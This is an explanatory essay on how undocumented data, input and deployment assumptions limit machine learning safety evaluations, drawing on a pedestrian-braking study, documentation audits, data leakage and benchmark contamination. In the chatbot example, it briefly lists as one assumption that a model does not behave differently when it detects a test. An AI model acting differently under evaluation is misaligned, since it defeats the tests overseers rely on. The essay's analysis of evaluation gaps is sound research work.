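# Undocumented data and deployment assumptions in machine learning systems, and how they limit safety evaluations

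## What an undocumented assumption is and how a safety result depends on it

A machine learning system is software whose behaviour comes at least partly from data. Developers fit a mathematical model to many examples instead of writing out rules for recognising a pedestrian or answering a question. Developers, regulators and outside assessors then run safety evaluations, which are tests or studies that aim to show whether, or how often, the system behaves harmfully. Each evaluation uses certain inputs and hardware in one setting, but its readers usually want to know how the system behaves in another, such as a public road or a working hospital. They have to make assumptions to apply the result to that other setting.

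Yang, Liang and Ma (2024) define a software assumption in *An exploratory study on automatic identification of assumptions* as development knowledge that people take for granted or accept as true without evidence. They acknowledge that engineers use the term differently, since one may call something an assumption that another calls a design decision, and that a statement that holds in one project can fail in the next. Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 machine learning practitioners for *Talking About the Assumption in the Room*. They use a firmer definition from informal logic, the branch of philosophy that studies everyday arguments, in which an assumption is a premise. If the premise is false, any conclusion that rests on it has weaker support.

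An assumption is something that people take as true without evidence, and on which a design decision or a conclusion depends. A conclusion depends on an assumption if the result would no longer support the conclusion were the assumption false. Suppose a detector finds the pedestrian in 990 of 1,000 test images. This supports the conclusion that it will work on a particular street in Leeds only if we assume that the street looks enough like the images. Without that assumption, the result only describes how the detector performed on the test images. The conclusion depends on the assumption whether or not anybody thought of it at the time.

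### Stated, unwritten and unnoticed

An assumption is undocumented when no document available to the evaluator or user states it. Whether an assumption is documented therefore depends on the reader. For example, an assumption recorded only on a company's internal wiki is undocumented for an outside auditor who cannot open the wiki.

*Assumptions Management in Software Development* (Lewis, Mahatham and Wrage, 2004) describes a prototype tool that collects the assumptions programmers record in source code comments. The team tried the tool on its own code. One recorded assumption was that a line contains fewer than 1,000,000 characters. The surrounding function depends on this because it divides the distance between two columns by a million, and would otherwise mistake a long line for a change of line. Another was that an assumption's type and description, joined together, would make a unique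 key. The team rejected this assumption in review because programmers copy and paste code, and two pasted comments would produce the same key. Reviewers could catch the mistake because someone had written the assumption down, which the paper says developers seldom do.

Other assumptions are known to someone on the team but not shared. *Unknown knowns* (2011), the abstract of a conference panel, describes knowledge that a customer has but the analyst never receives. The customer may withhold it for advantage, not realise its value, or try to explain it and fail. An engineer working on a driving dataset has this kind of knowledge if she remembers that the camera car stayed in the garage on wet days, and a colleague could learn it by asking her the right question.

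Asking people what they assumed does not uncover an assumption that nobody has noticed. Yang and colleagues recount a case involving Keras and TensorFlow, two software libraries for building neural networks. People ran Keras 2.2.2 on top of TensorFlow 1.3 and assumed the two were compatible. But the newer Keras passed an argument called "axis" to a TensorFlow function that did not accept it in version 1.3, so the call failed. The error exposed the assumption, but a detector gives no such error when it overlooks a child.

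Sometimes only someone outside the original decision can supply the missing premise. Mothilal and colleagues give the example of a developer who leaves certain text sources out of a language model's training data. A safety specialist in the same organisation later tries to infer why, but the inferred reason may not be the one the developer had.

### Domain, specification and requirement

Requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that works out what a system has to achieve, has a compact way of showing where such premises sit. Zave traces it to work with Michael Jackson that matured in their 1997 paper "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". The requirement R is a condition that people want to hold in the world. The specification S is what the machine must do at the points where it touches the world. The domain assumptions D are whatever is true of the world regardless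 of what the machine does. The three should stand in this relation:

D, S ⊨ R

In words: in every situation where D holds and the machine behaves as S prescribes, R holds as well.

*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) uses the example of a lift. Passengers want the car to stop at the floor, but the control program can only switch a motor and read sensors, so it depends on facts about the shaft. A rising car trips the floor's sensor when it is 8.25 inches below the floor, and it rises another 8 inches after the motor goes off. A program that cuts the motor when the sensor trips therefore stops the car a quarter of an inch short, which is close enough. Suppose that worn parts let the car coast for 14 inches instead. The program still meets its specification, but the car stops nearly six inches above the floor.

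Jackson argues that software can satisfy its specification and the outcome can still be a disaster. Yang and colleagues give an example from outside machine learning, the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Government reports blamed the crashes on invalid assumptions about the aircraft's manoeuvring software.

Jackson also insists that R must follow from D and S with no further knowledge of the environment. D can be divided into a written part, D₁, and an unwritten part, D₂, which contains the undocumented assumptions. It may well be that D₁, D₂, S ⊨ R holds but D₁, S ⊨ R does not. The developers are relying on the first relation, while a reader who has only their documents is missing premises needed to derive R.

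D must also describe the world as it will be once the machine is running, and a new machine can change traffic patterns and human habits in ways that are hard to predict. If drivers watch the road less because the car brakes by itself, the assumption that drivers are attentive, which was true during the test, becomes false once the car is in use.

### An automatic brake in fog

In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) apply the relation to a car that brakes for pedestrians. A learned detector reports pedestrians in camera images, with a confidence level for each. A program with no learned components applies the brake when a detected pedestrian is too close. R is that the car does not hit pedestrians, S is the combined behaviour of the detector and the braking program, and D includes the premise that a pedestrian in the road is visible to the camera.

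On a clear day, D is true, the detector picks out the pedestrian, the car stops, and the requirement holds. In fog, different conditions hold, D′, in which the pedestrian is there but barely visible in the image. The detector reports nothing, the braking program correctly does nothing, and the car hits the pedestrian, so D′, S ⊭ R. The code and the trained model's parameters are the same in both cases.

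The simulator runs that Bennaceur and colleagues report are less clear-cut than this. In 50% fog, with five runs for each type of pedestrian, the detector's confidence fell and it took longer to process each image. It sometimes detected adults late, and it missed children every time. But it had also missed children in clear weather, so fog cannot fully explain those failures. A separate assumption, that a pedestrian takes up enough of the image to be recognisable, had already failed. The results for adults are therefore better evidence about fog, though five runs is a small sample.

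Bennaceur and colleagues separate valid failures, which occur under conditions the system ought to handle, from spurious ones, which occur outside its intended domain. They would count a crash in 50% fog as a valid failure of the brake, because cars plausibly meet such fog, but would exclude conditions too extreme to be realistic. Sorting failures this way requires someone to have defined the intended domain beforehand. If the makers never wrote it down, they can declare any inconvenient crash out of scope afterwards.

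Under the same relation, a manufacturer that acknowledges a failure can change S (for instance, by retraining the detector), revise R, or narrow D by announcing that the brake is not for use in fog. Narrowing D is by far the cheapest option for the manufacturer, but it makes someone else responsible for noticing the fog.

### Why learning makes this harder

An engineer who doubts the lift program can find the line that cuts the motor and ask what fact about the shaft justifies it, but the detector has no such line to examine. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the data specify how a learned component should function, and this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible combination of inputs. Safety then depends on assuming a kind of smoothness, in which an input that lies between two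 training examples gets an answer that lies between theirs. This is hard to guarantee for some learning methods.

So D and S, which Zave and Jackson kept separate, become mixed. The baseline detector in the braking study was trained on COCO, a general collection of labelled photographs. The proportion of small children and foggy streets in those photographs became part of S without anyone having to decide on it. The National Academies mention an image classifier for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. Its behaviour depended on the assumption that bears stand in snow, which nobody had specified.

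The National Academies report that formal methods cover only narrow properties and do not scale to large neural networks, so engineers must currently rely on testing to verify these systems. The safety result therefore depends heavily on how the tests relate to actual use.

### Distributions, validity and the operational design domain

In statistics, a distribution is a range of cases together with how often each occurs. The training distribution is the one the model learned from, such as chest scans from a university hospital. The test distribution is made up of the inputs and conditions under which evaluators examined the system, such as later scans from the same hospital. The deployment distribution is made up of the inputs and conditions in actual use, which might be scans of patients at a rural clinic.

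Distribution shift is a difference between the data or conditions in which a system is trained or tested and those in which it is used. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system that is trained at a university hospital and then used at one that treats mainly military veterans or rural patients. Such a shift can cause harm even when it introduces no new kinds of cases. Statistical learning tends to reduce errors on common cases at the expense of more errors on rare ones, so errors rise when the rare cases become common.

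External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the setting where it was obtained. An error rate can be accurate for the university hospital but have very little external validity at the clinic.

An operational design domain is a statement of the conditions in which a system's makers intend it to work. For example, the National Academies describe a driver-assistance system meant only for freeways, in daytime and good weather. Such a statement is a documented part of D, but documenting the conditions does not enforce them. Even if a car uses a learned component to check for fog, that component will sometimes be wrong.

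### From "it behaved acceptably" to "it will behave acceptably"

Every safety evaluation that anyone uses to justify deployment makes roughly the following argument.

1. In these tests, the system behaved acceptably.
2. The data behind the system and the tests are what the evaluators take them to be.
3. The inputs in use resemble the inputs in the tests, both in kind and in frequency.
4. The system in use is the one the evaluators tested, and it runs in conditions that are similar in the ways that matter.
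5. Therefore, it will behave acceptably in use.

Only line 1 comes from running the tests. Data assumptions enter at line 2, input assumptions at line 3 and deployment assumptions at line 4.

For the brake, line 2 includes the assumptions that the people who labelled the images marked every pedestrian and that none of the test images were also used for training. Line 3 covers fog, children and anything else that might appear in front of the camera. Line 4 covers the rest of the car, including the speed of its computer. Bennaceur and colleagues tried a more accurate detector that took 7.22 milliseconds per image instead of the original's 5.62, and the car then braked too late at short distances. A slower processor could presumably also make the car brake too late, even with a detector that had passed its tests.

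The US rule for automatic brakes on new cars, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, states some of these premises explicitly. The track must be dry, and testers run no tests in rain or fog. Daylight tests need at least 2,000 lux of ambient light and dark tests allow at most 0.2, which leaves out dusk and most lit streets at night. Those conditions belong to line 3. The sensors must be clean and the tyres must be the originals at the recommended pressure, which belongs to line 4. Because the rule states its test conditions, a reader can tell that a pass is no evidence of how the brakes perform in fog.

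Carmakers have to comply from September 2029. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration proposed moving that deadline to 2031 in its November 2026 announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, and reported that current automatic brakes have trouble at high speed and in low light. The standard includes tests in the dark, which can reveal problems there before a car goes on sale, but none of its tests can reveal problems in fog.

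The argument has the same form for a language model. Suppose a developer sends a chatbot 1,000 dangerous requests and the chatbot refuses 990. Line 2 is now the assumption that the requests, or close copies, were not in the training data. Line 3 is the assumption that real users will ask in similar words and languages, and give up about as easily as the testers did. Line 4 is the assumption that the product runs the same version of the model with the same instructions and tools, and that the model behaves no differently when it detects a test.

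If one of these premises is false, the conclusion may still be true, but the tests are no longer a reason to believe it, and more tests of the same kind would not change that. The brake might work well in rain, but another ten thousand runs on a dry track would reduce the uncertainty only about dry tracks.

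## Why assumptions go unrecorded

An assumption can get lost at several points between the person who makes it and the evaluator who relies on it. The engineer who remembers that the camera car stayed in the garage on wet days first has to recognise that this matters and write it down. The people who train the detector then have to hear of it and tell the people who build the detector into a car. Finally, the company has to let someone include it in the published documentation. Interviews with practitioners show how the early steps fail, and audits show how much is missing from the published documents.

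### Recognising an assumption and writing it down

The 22 practitioners whom Mothilal and colleagues interviewed disagreed about what an assumption is. Some described assumptions as givens outside the technical work. One developer's example was that numbers can model human behaviour, since otherwise there would be no work to do. People who think this way seldom say what conclusion an assumption supports, so nobody has much reason to examine it. The assumption may later become a requirement because someone with authority approved it, or end up as a line in a limitations section.

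Others tied assumptions to a particular part of the work, such as data quality. A machine learning scientist said the team treats an empty field as simply empty. In hospital records, for example, an empty field might mean that a patient never had a test, or that nobody entered a normal result. Such assumptions are easier to check because their purpose is clear, but the scientist said the team did not have time to check everything.

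The interviewees mostly looked for assumptions after something had gone wrong or a result looked too good. One technical lead's team explores its data briefly, takes some things for granted and builds a model. If the model performs much better than expected, the team checks whether one of the most influential inputs gives away the answer, a fault known as data leakage. Another interviewee becomes suspicious when data fall too neatly into categories. A third said that questions usually start when a result has unexpected consequences for the business. Mothilal and colleagues connect this to how machine learning projects run. Teams start with less information than they would like, learn by trial and error, and have no agreed procedure for handling the assumptions they find.

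Many false assumptions go unnoticed because they do not produce surprising test results. For example, if a detector's training images show only dry days and the test images, taken by the same camera car, do too, the detector gets the score everyone expected.

Written records were usually informal. Some organisations require a separate section for assumptions, while some practitioners mention them in passing in a change log. A few teams keep a dedicated assumptions tracker, but one interviewee said that such tools mostly hold simple descriptions and the name of whoever is responsible. They rarely record why the team made the assumption or what depends on it. Many interviewees said that people forget assumptions they do not write down straight away. One technical lead rewrites each assumption several times to make it short and clear, and then forgets what it originally meant.

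Even a written assumption may go unread. A lead data scientist said they consult the technical documents, datasets and benchmarks when using a language model, but treat the system card (the developer's report on the model's testing and safety) as mere "terms and conditions".

Mothilal and colleagues chose their interviewees from 52 volunteers in online AI communities and say the sample may not be representative. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how assumptions get lost than of how often this happens.

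### Passing information between teams

*Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems* (Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya, 2021) examines what happens when one group passes its work to another. Typically, a data scientist builds a model, a software engineer builds it into a larger system, and operations staff run it. The researchers interviewed 20 practitioners between November 2019 and July 2020 and collected examples of mismatches, meaning cases where someone makes a wrong assumption about part of the system and a colleague could have prevented the problem by sharing information. They excluded problems internal to one group and problems that sharing information could not solve, such as a shortage of data.

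This left 140 mismatches. A single mismatch could involve up to three missing pieces of information, and the total came to 232.

| Subject of the missing information | Share of the 232 | Most common omission, with its share of the category |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 36% | Test cases and test data (17%); specifications and interfaces (17%) |
| Operational environment | 16% | Logs, performance measurements and user feedback from the running system (54%) |
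| Task and purpose | 15% | Business goals (29%) |
| Raw data | 10% | Details of collection, such as method, time and place (48%) |
| Development environment | 9% | Programming languages and tools (45%) |
| Operational data | 8% | Statistics on the data in use (37%) |
| Training data | 6% | Steps for preparing the data (62%) |

The detail about the garage on wet days would belong under raw data, with other information about how the data were collected. Another 14% of the omissions about trained models concerned decisions, assumptions, limitations and constraints that affect how others can use the model.

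Some of these omissions weaken testing. Software engineers who did receive test data from data scientists said it was often inadequate because it contained no faulty inputs and nothing unlike the training data. Data scientists also lacked information from running systems. One described being asked to investigate a bad prediction without the input that caused it, which made the error impossible to reproduce.

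Only 6% of the omissions concerned training data, but this does not show that teams document training data well. Lewis and colleagues could count a mismatch only if someone had noticed a problem and traced it to missing information. A missing interface specification can stop an engineer's work the same day, but nobody may ever notice missing information about training data. The sample is also small. Six per cent of 232 is about 14 cases, so the 62% in the last row represents eight or nine cases.

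A follow-up survey also suggests that teams undervalue this information. Lewis and colleagues asked 31 practitioners, 15 of them from the interviews, how important it is to share each item. The version of the training data ranked last. It was considered important or very important by 12 of 16 data scientists, 5 of 10 software engineers and 2 of the 5 other respondents. This surprised the researchers, since finding out why a model misbehaves would seem to require the exact data behind it.

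Measurements from the running system received the most "not important" answers, even though the interviews had revealed 20 mismatches about them. The survey included very few operations staff. When the researchers asked interviewees to suggest some, most could not name anyone on their team in that role.

All of these people helped build or run systems, and most could in principle have asked a colleague about undocumented assumptions, but an external evaluator usually has to rely on what the team chose to write for outsiders.

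### What datasheets and model cards ask for

Two standard forms exist for recording these assumptions. A datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, is a set of questions about why a dataset was created, what it contains, how it was collected, cleaned and labelled, which uses suit it, and who maintains it. A model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, is a short report that accompanies a trained model. It has sections for the model's details, intended use, training data, evaluation data, performance measures, ethical considerations, caveats, and factors that may affect performance, such as lighting or the group a person belongs to.

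According to Mothilal and colleagues, neither form has a direct question about assumptions. Instead, questions about each stage of the work are meant to bring out hidden assumptions. Other toolkits prompt people to list their assumptions, but such a list leaves out the ones nobody has noticed. Mothilal and colleagues expected the same problem in their own interviews, so they added a second part in which the practitioners analysed passages from the documentation of three language models (PaLM 2, BLOOM and Llama 2) to examine assumptions that were not their own.

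A standard question for documenting paid annotators, the people who label or rate data, is whether the developer prioritized particular perspectives or subgroups when choosing them, and if so how. Google's PaLM 2 report answered "No." The answer omits everything a reader would need to judge that choice. If the aim was an inclusive group of annotators, Google was assuming that a group can be inclusive without anyone seeking out particular perspectives. It may also have assumed that deliberately adjusting the group would be worse than leaving it alone.

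Mothilal and colleagues suggest a more demanding form. The writer first states the target, which is the conclusion or goal that the assumption supports. The writer then explains what the target's terms mean, why the chosen action is appropriate, and how it will achieve the target. This form would probably have produced a longer answer than "No", but the researchers acknowledge that it helps only once someone has identified the assumption.

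An engineer whose camera car recorded only on dry days would be unlikely to mention this in a form field labeled "assumptions", because to her it was just how the garage worked. She probably would mention it if asked, "On which days did the car not record, and why?" But whoever writes that question must already suspect that the weather matters, and a general form for every kind of dataset cannot include all such questions.

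Lewis and colleagues argue that documents such as model cards help people choose or assess an existing dataset or model but omit much of what engineers and operations staff need. A model card might describe the evaluation data in full but leave out how much memory the model requires.

### What published cards leave out

Most large audits of model cards use Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) examined 32,111 cards there. Developers filled in the training section most consistently, and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least. Most heavily downloaded models had a card, but the cards varied widely in how informative they were.

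A section of a model card can have a heading but no content. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) classed 60% of model cards as undocumented. In its sample of 378 cards, more than half had headings for training data and intended use, but developers left these sections and the evaluation data section empty most often. A safety evaluator needs the information from all three to compare a test with a proposed use.

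*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that over 90% of 100 model cards from Hugging Face covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. Only about 60% described out-of-scope uses, and although many mentioned limitations and safety evaluation, few discussed them in any depth. The figure for evaluation metrics seems to contradict the earlier audit of 32,111 cards, which found evaluation among the least complete sections. The smaller study selected its cards to cover a variety of models, so it may have missed many of the neglected ones, and documentation may also have improved. Both audits found little detail on limitations.

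The template may matter less than who fills it in. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) compared documentation from several sources using 22 questions drawn from the model card proposal. Companies' own cards had the highest average score on 11 questions, and cards in repositories on GitHub, a site for sharing code, had the highest on eight. Cards on Hugging Face were less likely to contain most of the information. Some GitHub projects whose documentation never mentioned model cards described the intended use at least as well as projects that used them, but rarely discussed ethical considerations. The form may therefore prompt people to raise subjects they would otherwise skip, but it does not seem to make them precise, since the study found that information was often vague in all kinds of documentation.

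### What the large developers disclose

Gaps in what the largest developers publish affect far more people than gaps in a hobbyist's model card. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their flagship models as of May 2025, using 100 indicators worth one point each. (A foundation model is a large, general model, such as the one behind a chatbot, that developers adapt to many uses.) The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

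The average in 2024 was 58, but the two years are not directly comparable because only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and the team made several of the others stricter. Some companies did become less open. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computation it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

Many of the missing points concern assumptions that connect test results to actual use. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed the overlap between its training and test data, so outsiders have to assume that the model had not already seen the questions. None gave detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model, and on average companies earned only 25% of the points for usage data. This makes it hard to judge whether test inputs resemble real ones. Six companies disclosed no protocol for numbering and retiring versions, so a customer may struggle to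 confirm that the model on sale is the one that was tested.

The companies disclosed the least about training data. They earned 15% of the points for basic properties such as the data's size and mix of languages, and eight of them earned none. They were much more willing to publish results. Twelve of the 13 reported evaluations of their models' capabilities, but only four reported evaluations of risk at release, and only IBM gave enough detail for outsiders to repeat its risk evaluation.

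Publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, does not fill these gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases of model weights, and none included the account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. Such an account is possible, since Mozilla also mentions a Swiss public consortium that released its national model with the data and training code.

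For AI agents, the missing information often concerns the product as a whole. An agent is a language model inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions so that it can act. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents, as of the end of December 2025. They found no public information for 17% of all entries, but for 56% of the safety entries (135 of 240). That safety share was 66% for agents that automate business processes and 44% for chat products.

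Only four of the 30 agents (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) had a system card for the agent itself. For most of the others, a reader looking for evidence of safety has to start from tests of the underlying model and assume that the scaffold does not change the results much. Staufer and colleagues doubt this because an agent's dangerous behaviour also depends on its planning, tools and memory.

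### Withheld, unknown or just not found

A blank in one of these indexes means that the researchers found no adequate public information. The company may be keeping the information private, or it may never have had it. Staufer and colleagues therefore recorded "none found" where they found nothing and "none" only where they could confirm that something did not exist. The 135 blank safety entries may include tests that companies ran but did not publish. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 made substantive comments.

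Some companies may not have made the effort. According to Stanford CRFM's web page *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the centre contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024. One company that declined said its team was too busy. Companies' scores also rose by almost 10 points on average after they could respond to a first draft, so low scores may partly reflect a lack of engagement.

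Other companies have legal and commercial reasons to withhold information. Several developers face copyright lawsuits over training data, and Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. A published list of sources could presumably help future claimants. Wan and colleagues also suggest that reporting a model's risks could expose a company to claims from customers the model later harms. Companies also invest heavily in computing power and may not want rivals to know how they use it.

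Security is a weaker excuse for nondisclosure than it first appears. Anthropic and Google both cite it when they decline to disclose certain information, but both described their measures against theft of model weights in enough detail to earn the point for that indicator. Wan and colleagues think companies can describe such measures with little or no loss of security.

These pressures do not explain why companies differ so much. IBM earned all 34 points for data, computing power and other resources that go into a model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude that openness is largely a matter of choice. That seems partly right, but IBM may also have had less to lose by being open than others would. It sells to businesses, which may want to know about training data before they take on a model's risks, and it put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10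 million. A company that has spent far more and is defending a copyright lawsuit has more to lose.

Sometimes the developer does not have the information. A company that trains its model on rented computers may have to ask their owner how much electricity the training used. IBM and Writer, which sell models to other businesses, say they lack information about how those businesses use the models. Wan and colleagues now give a point to a company that says it lacks a piece of information and names the party that has it, so an evaluator at least knows where to ask.

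Agents make it more common for companies not to know all the assumptions behind a product, because several companies contribute to it. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, lets businesses build their own agents on OpenAI's models. HubSpot cannot anticipate every setting in which customers will use their agents, and customers cannot inspect the model. Each has to assume something about the other's part, and no single company could list all the assumptions even if it wanted to.

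A confidentiality agreement or a legal duty to disclose may be enough for an evaluator to obtain information that a company has recorded but withheld. If nobody has a record of it, someone has to reconstruct it from the data and code, or run new tests.

### What standard evaluation methods take for granted

Even an evaluator with complete documentation would add assumptions built into the usual evaluation methods. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) examined 200 papers from leading conferences on language processing, computer vision and medical imaging between 2017 and 2021. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 175 (90%) used test data from the same distribution as the training data, and only 53 used any other kind; some used both. Only 26 gave error bars or another measure of how much the result might vary.

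Hutchinson and colleagues describe six assumptions that together turn a broad question, how a model will affect the setting in which people use it, into a narrow one about accuracy. They write this as a chain of approximations:

Understand(Model + Ecosystem) ≈ Utility(Model + Ecosystem) ≈ Utility(Ŷ, X, Y) ≈ Utility(Ŷ, Y) ≈ E[Utility(ŷ, y)] ≈ P(ŷ = y) ≈ P(ŷ′ = y′)

"Ecosystem" means the people and technology around the model. X is the input, Y is the correct answer and Ŷ is the model's answer. Lowercase letters stand for single cases, E for an average over cases and P for a probability. The marks in the last term indicate test data. For the automatic brake, the steps would be roughly as follows.

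1. Only the consequences of using the detector matter, so the evaluator ignores how the developers obtained the images.
2. The consequences depend only on the image, the detector's answer and the correct answer, so the evaluator ignores a driver who pays less attention because the car brakes by itself.
3. The image no longer matters once the detector has answered, so missing a pedestrian on the pavement counts the same as missing one who is crossing the road.
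4. A number can express the effect on each person, and the evaluator can average these numbers.
5. All errors are equally bad, so braking for a shadow counts the same as failing to brake for a child.
6. Accuracy on the test images is close to accuracy on the road.

Few evaluations make all six assumptions in full. Robustness tests, for instance, often drop the last one by changing the data but keep the others. Hutchinson and colleagues doubt that anyone can always avoid all six, and recommend that evaluators document the ones they make.

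Most papers in the sample aimed to compare learning methods, so it was reasonable for them to use a common test set and a single score, which are convenient for that purpose. The same procedure causes problems when a developer uses it to decide whether a product is safe to release. The sample consists of research papers and ends in 2021, so its percentages do not describe how companies now test language models for safety.

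Many such tests still rest on the assumption that all errors are equally bad. A chatbot that refuses 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests has a refusal rate of 99%, whether the ten it answers are all about picking locks or all about making nerve agents.

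## Assumptions in the training data and the training procedure

To build the pedestrian detector, people chose where to send the camera car, discarded some images, marked the pedestrians in the rest, filled gaps in the records, set some images aside for testing and ran the training program. Each step adds its own assumptions, and a false assumption can undermine a safety claim.

### Collecting and filtering

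Developers who collect data usually assume that the places, times and people they record represent those the system will encounter. Driving data recorded only on dry days clearly breaks this assumption, but many differences are harder to spot. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, describe models that learned to detect pneumonia in images from one hospital but did not generalize to another, because the two hospitals produced their images in subtly different ways. Anyone who claims that such a model will miss few cases elsewhere is assuming that the equipment makes no difference.

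Developers then discard some of the data they collected, assuming that the discarded cases do not matter to the claims they will make about the model. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study on predicting autism that excluded borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. Suppose a model is wrong about 5% of clear cases and 40% of borderline ones, and one patient in ten is borderline. The filtered test gives an error rate of 5%, but in a clinic the rate would be 8.5%. Leaving ambiguous cases out of training can be justified, but the error rate misleads readers when developers filter the test data the same way and do not say so next to it.

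Developers can also base safety claims on filtering. A developer might remove texts about making weapons from a language model's training data and then claim that the model cannot explain how to make them. This claim assumes that the filter found nearly all such texts, and that the model cannot work out the answer from the chemistry texts that remain.

### A misleading record of pneumonia patients

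Each training example usually comes with a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give. Developers tend to assume that a label means what its name suggests. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the best-known counterexample, a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit the patients at high risk and treat the others at home.

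The most accurate model, a neural network, scored 0.86 on a measure of how often a model ranks a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived. Logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, scored 0.77. But another program, which learned readable rules from the same records, had produced the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

The rule described the records correctly. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The label "survived" really meant "survived with the treatment this patient received", and the model had no information about the treatment. The records therefore supported an estimate of

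P(death | asthma, usual care)

but anyone deciding whether to send a patient home needs

P(death | asthma, treatment at home)

The records contained little evidence about this second probability, because hospitals rarely sent such patients home. This gap undermines the safety claim that patients the model rates as low risk can safely go without hospital care.

An ordinary test could not have revealed the problem, because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients. Asthma was therefore associated with a lower death rate in both groups, and a model that used this pattern scored better. The researchers could have corrected the network for asthma once they knew about the pattern. They chose logistic regression instead because they could not tell whether the network had learned other patterns like it that no readable rule had exposed.

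### Filling in missing values

Medical records have many gaps, and many learning methods need a number in every field. Developers often fill the gaps with an average of the recorded values, which assumes that patients without a measurement resemble patients with one.

Suppose doctors measure blood oxygen only in patients who look seriously ill. Of 1,000 patients, 300 are measured, and their average reading is 88%, which is dangerously low. The other 700 would have had readings of around 97%. Filling the gaps with the average gives 700 fairly healthy people a reading of 88%, and a model trained on these records may learn that 88% is usually harmless. This undermines the claim that the model will flag patients with dangerous readings. As in the asthma example, a test set with gaps filled the same way would hide the error.

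### Leakage between training and test data

Developers who split their data into training and test sets assume that the model learns nothing in training that would help it on the test set but not in use. Leakage occurs when this assumption fails. Kapoor and Narayanan define it as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the outcome that arises from data collection, sampling or preparation. Because the relationship is absent in use, leakage usually makes a model look better than it is.

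Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 papers, covering 17 scientific fields, that reported errors in research based on machine learning. All 22 identified leakage, and together the errors affected 294 papers. By May 2024, Princeton University's running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 such reports from 30 fields, with 648 affected papers. These totals do not measure what proportion of research has the problem, because Kapoor and Narayanan searched for reports of errors instead of sampling papers at random. They consider their count a lower bound, since most of the reviewers had read the papers without checking the code or data.

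Their classification has eight types of leakage. Four involve poor separation between the two sets:

- having no test set at all
- preparing the data before splitting them
- using all the data to choose the input variables
- leaving duplicates that end up on both sides

Data preparation steps that look harmless can leak information from the test set into training. For example, developers sometimes copy examples of a rare disease so that the model sees enough of them. If they make the copies before splitting the data, the same patient can appear in both the training and test sets. Filling in missing values with an average over the whole dataset also causes leakage, because the average includes test data.

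Training data can also include inputs that the model should not have. One study predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether the patient took drugs for it. Recognizing that this input gives away the answer requires medical knowledge, so no general rule can identify every such input.

In the remaining three types, the test set does not represent the cases the claim is about. The test data may predate the training data, the sample may be biased (as in the autism study), or the two sets may contain related examples. One study of tissue images claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients but had images of the same patients in its training and test sets. This overlap would have been acceptable if the claim had been about new images of those patients. Tools can find some kinds of leakage in code, but whether a split leaks can depend on a claim that is not in the code.

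Kapoor and Narayanan also tried to reproduce research on predicting civil wars, a field in which complex models seemed to perform far better than older statistical methods. Every paper in their review that reported this advantage failed to reproduce because of leakage. With the errors corrected, the complex models did not do substantially better than logistic regression. Peer review at leading political science journals had not caught the leakage.

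### Test questions in a language model's training text

The equivalent problem in language models is contamination, where test questions get into the text that a model learns from. A hospital team can decide which patients go into which set, but a developer that gathers text from the web has to assume that the text does not contain the test questions. People soon copy a new benchmark (a published set of test questions) into code repositories, forums and other datasets, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026). Even a benchmark with restricted access may reach a model through merged datasets or another model's output.

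*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, which are language models that have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions and answers from the same test that were not in the prompt. A question counted as leaked only if the model exactly reproduced the whole question, any answer options and the reference answer, ignoring differences in capitals and spacing. One model also reproduced the misspelling "examble".

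The table shows three of the 20 benchmarks: HumanEval (programming problems), OpenBookQA (school science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The averages cover all 20.

| Base model | HumanEval leaked | OpenBookQA leaked | GSM8K leaked | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 0.8% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 0% | 5.1% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
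| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0% | 4.4% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

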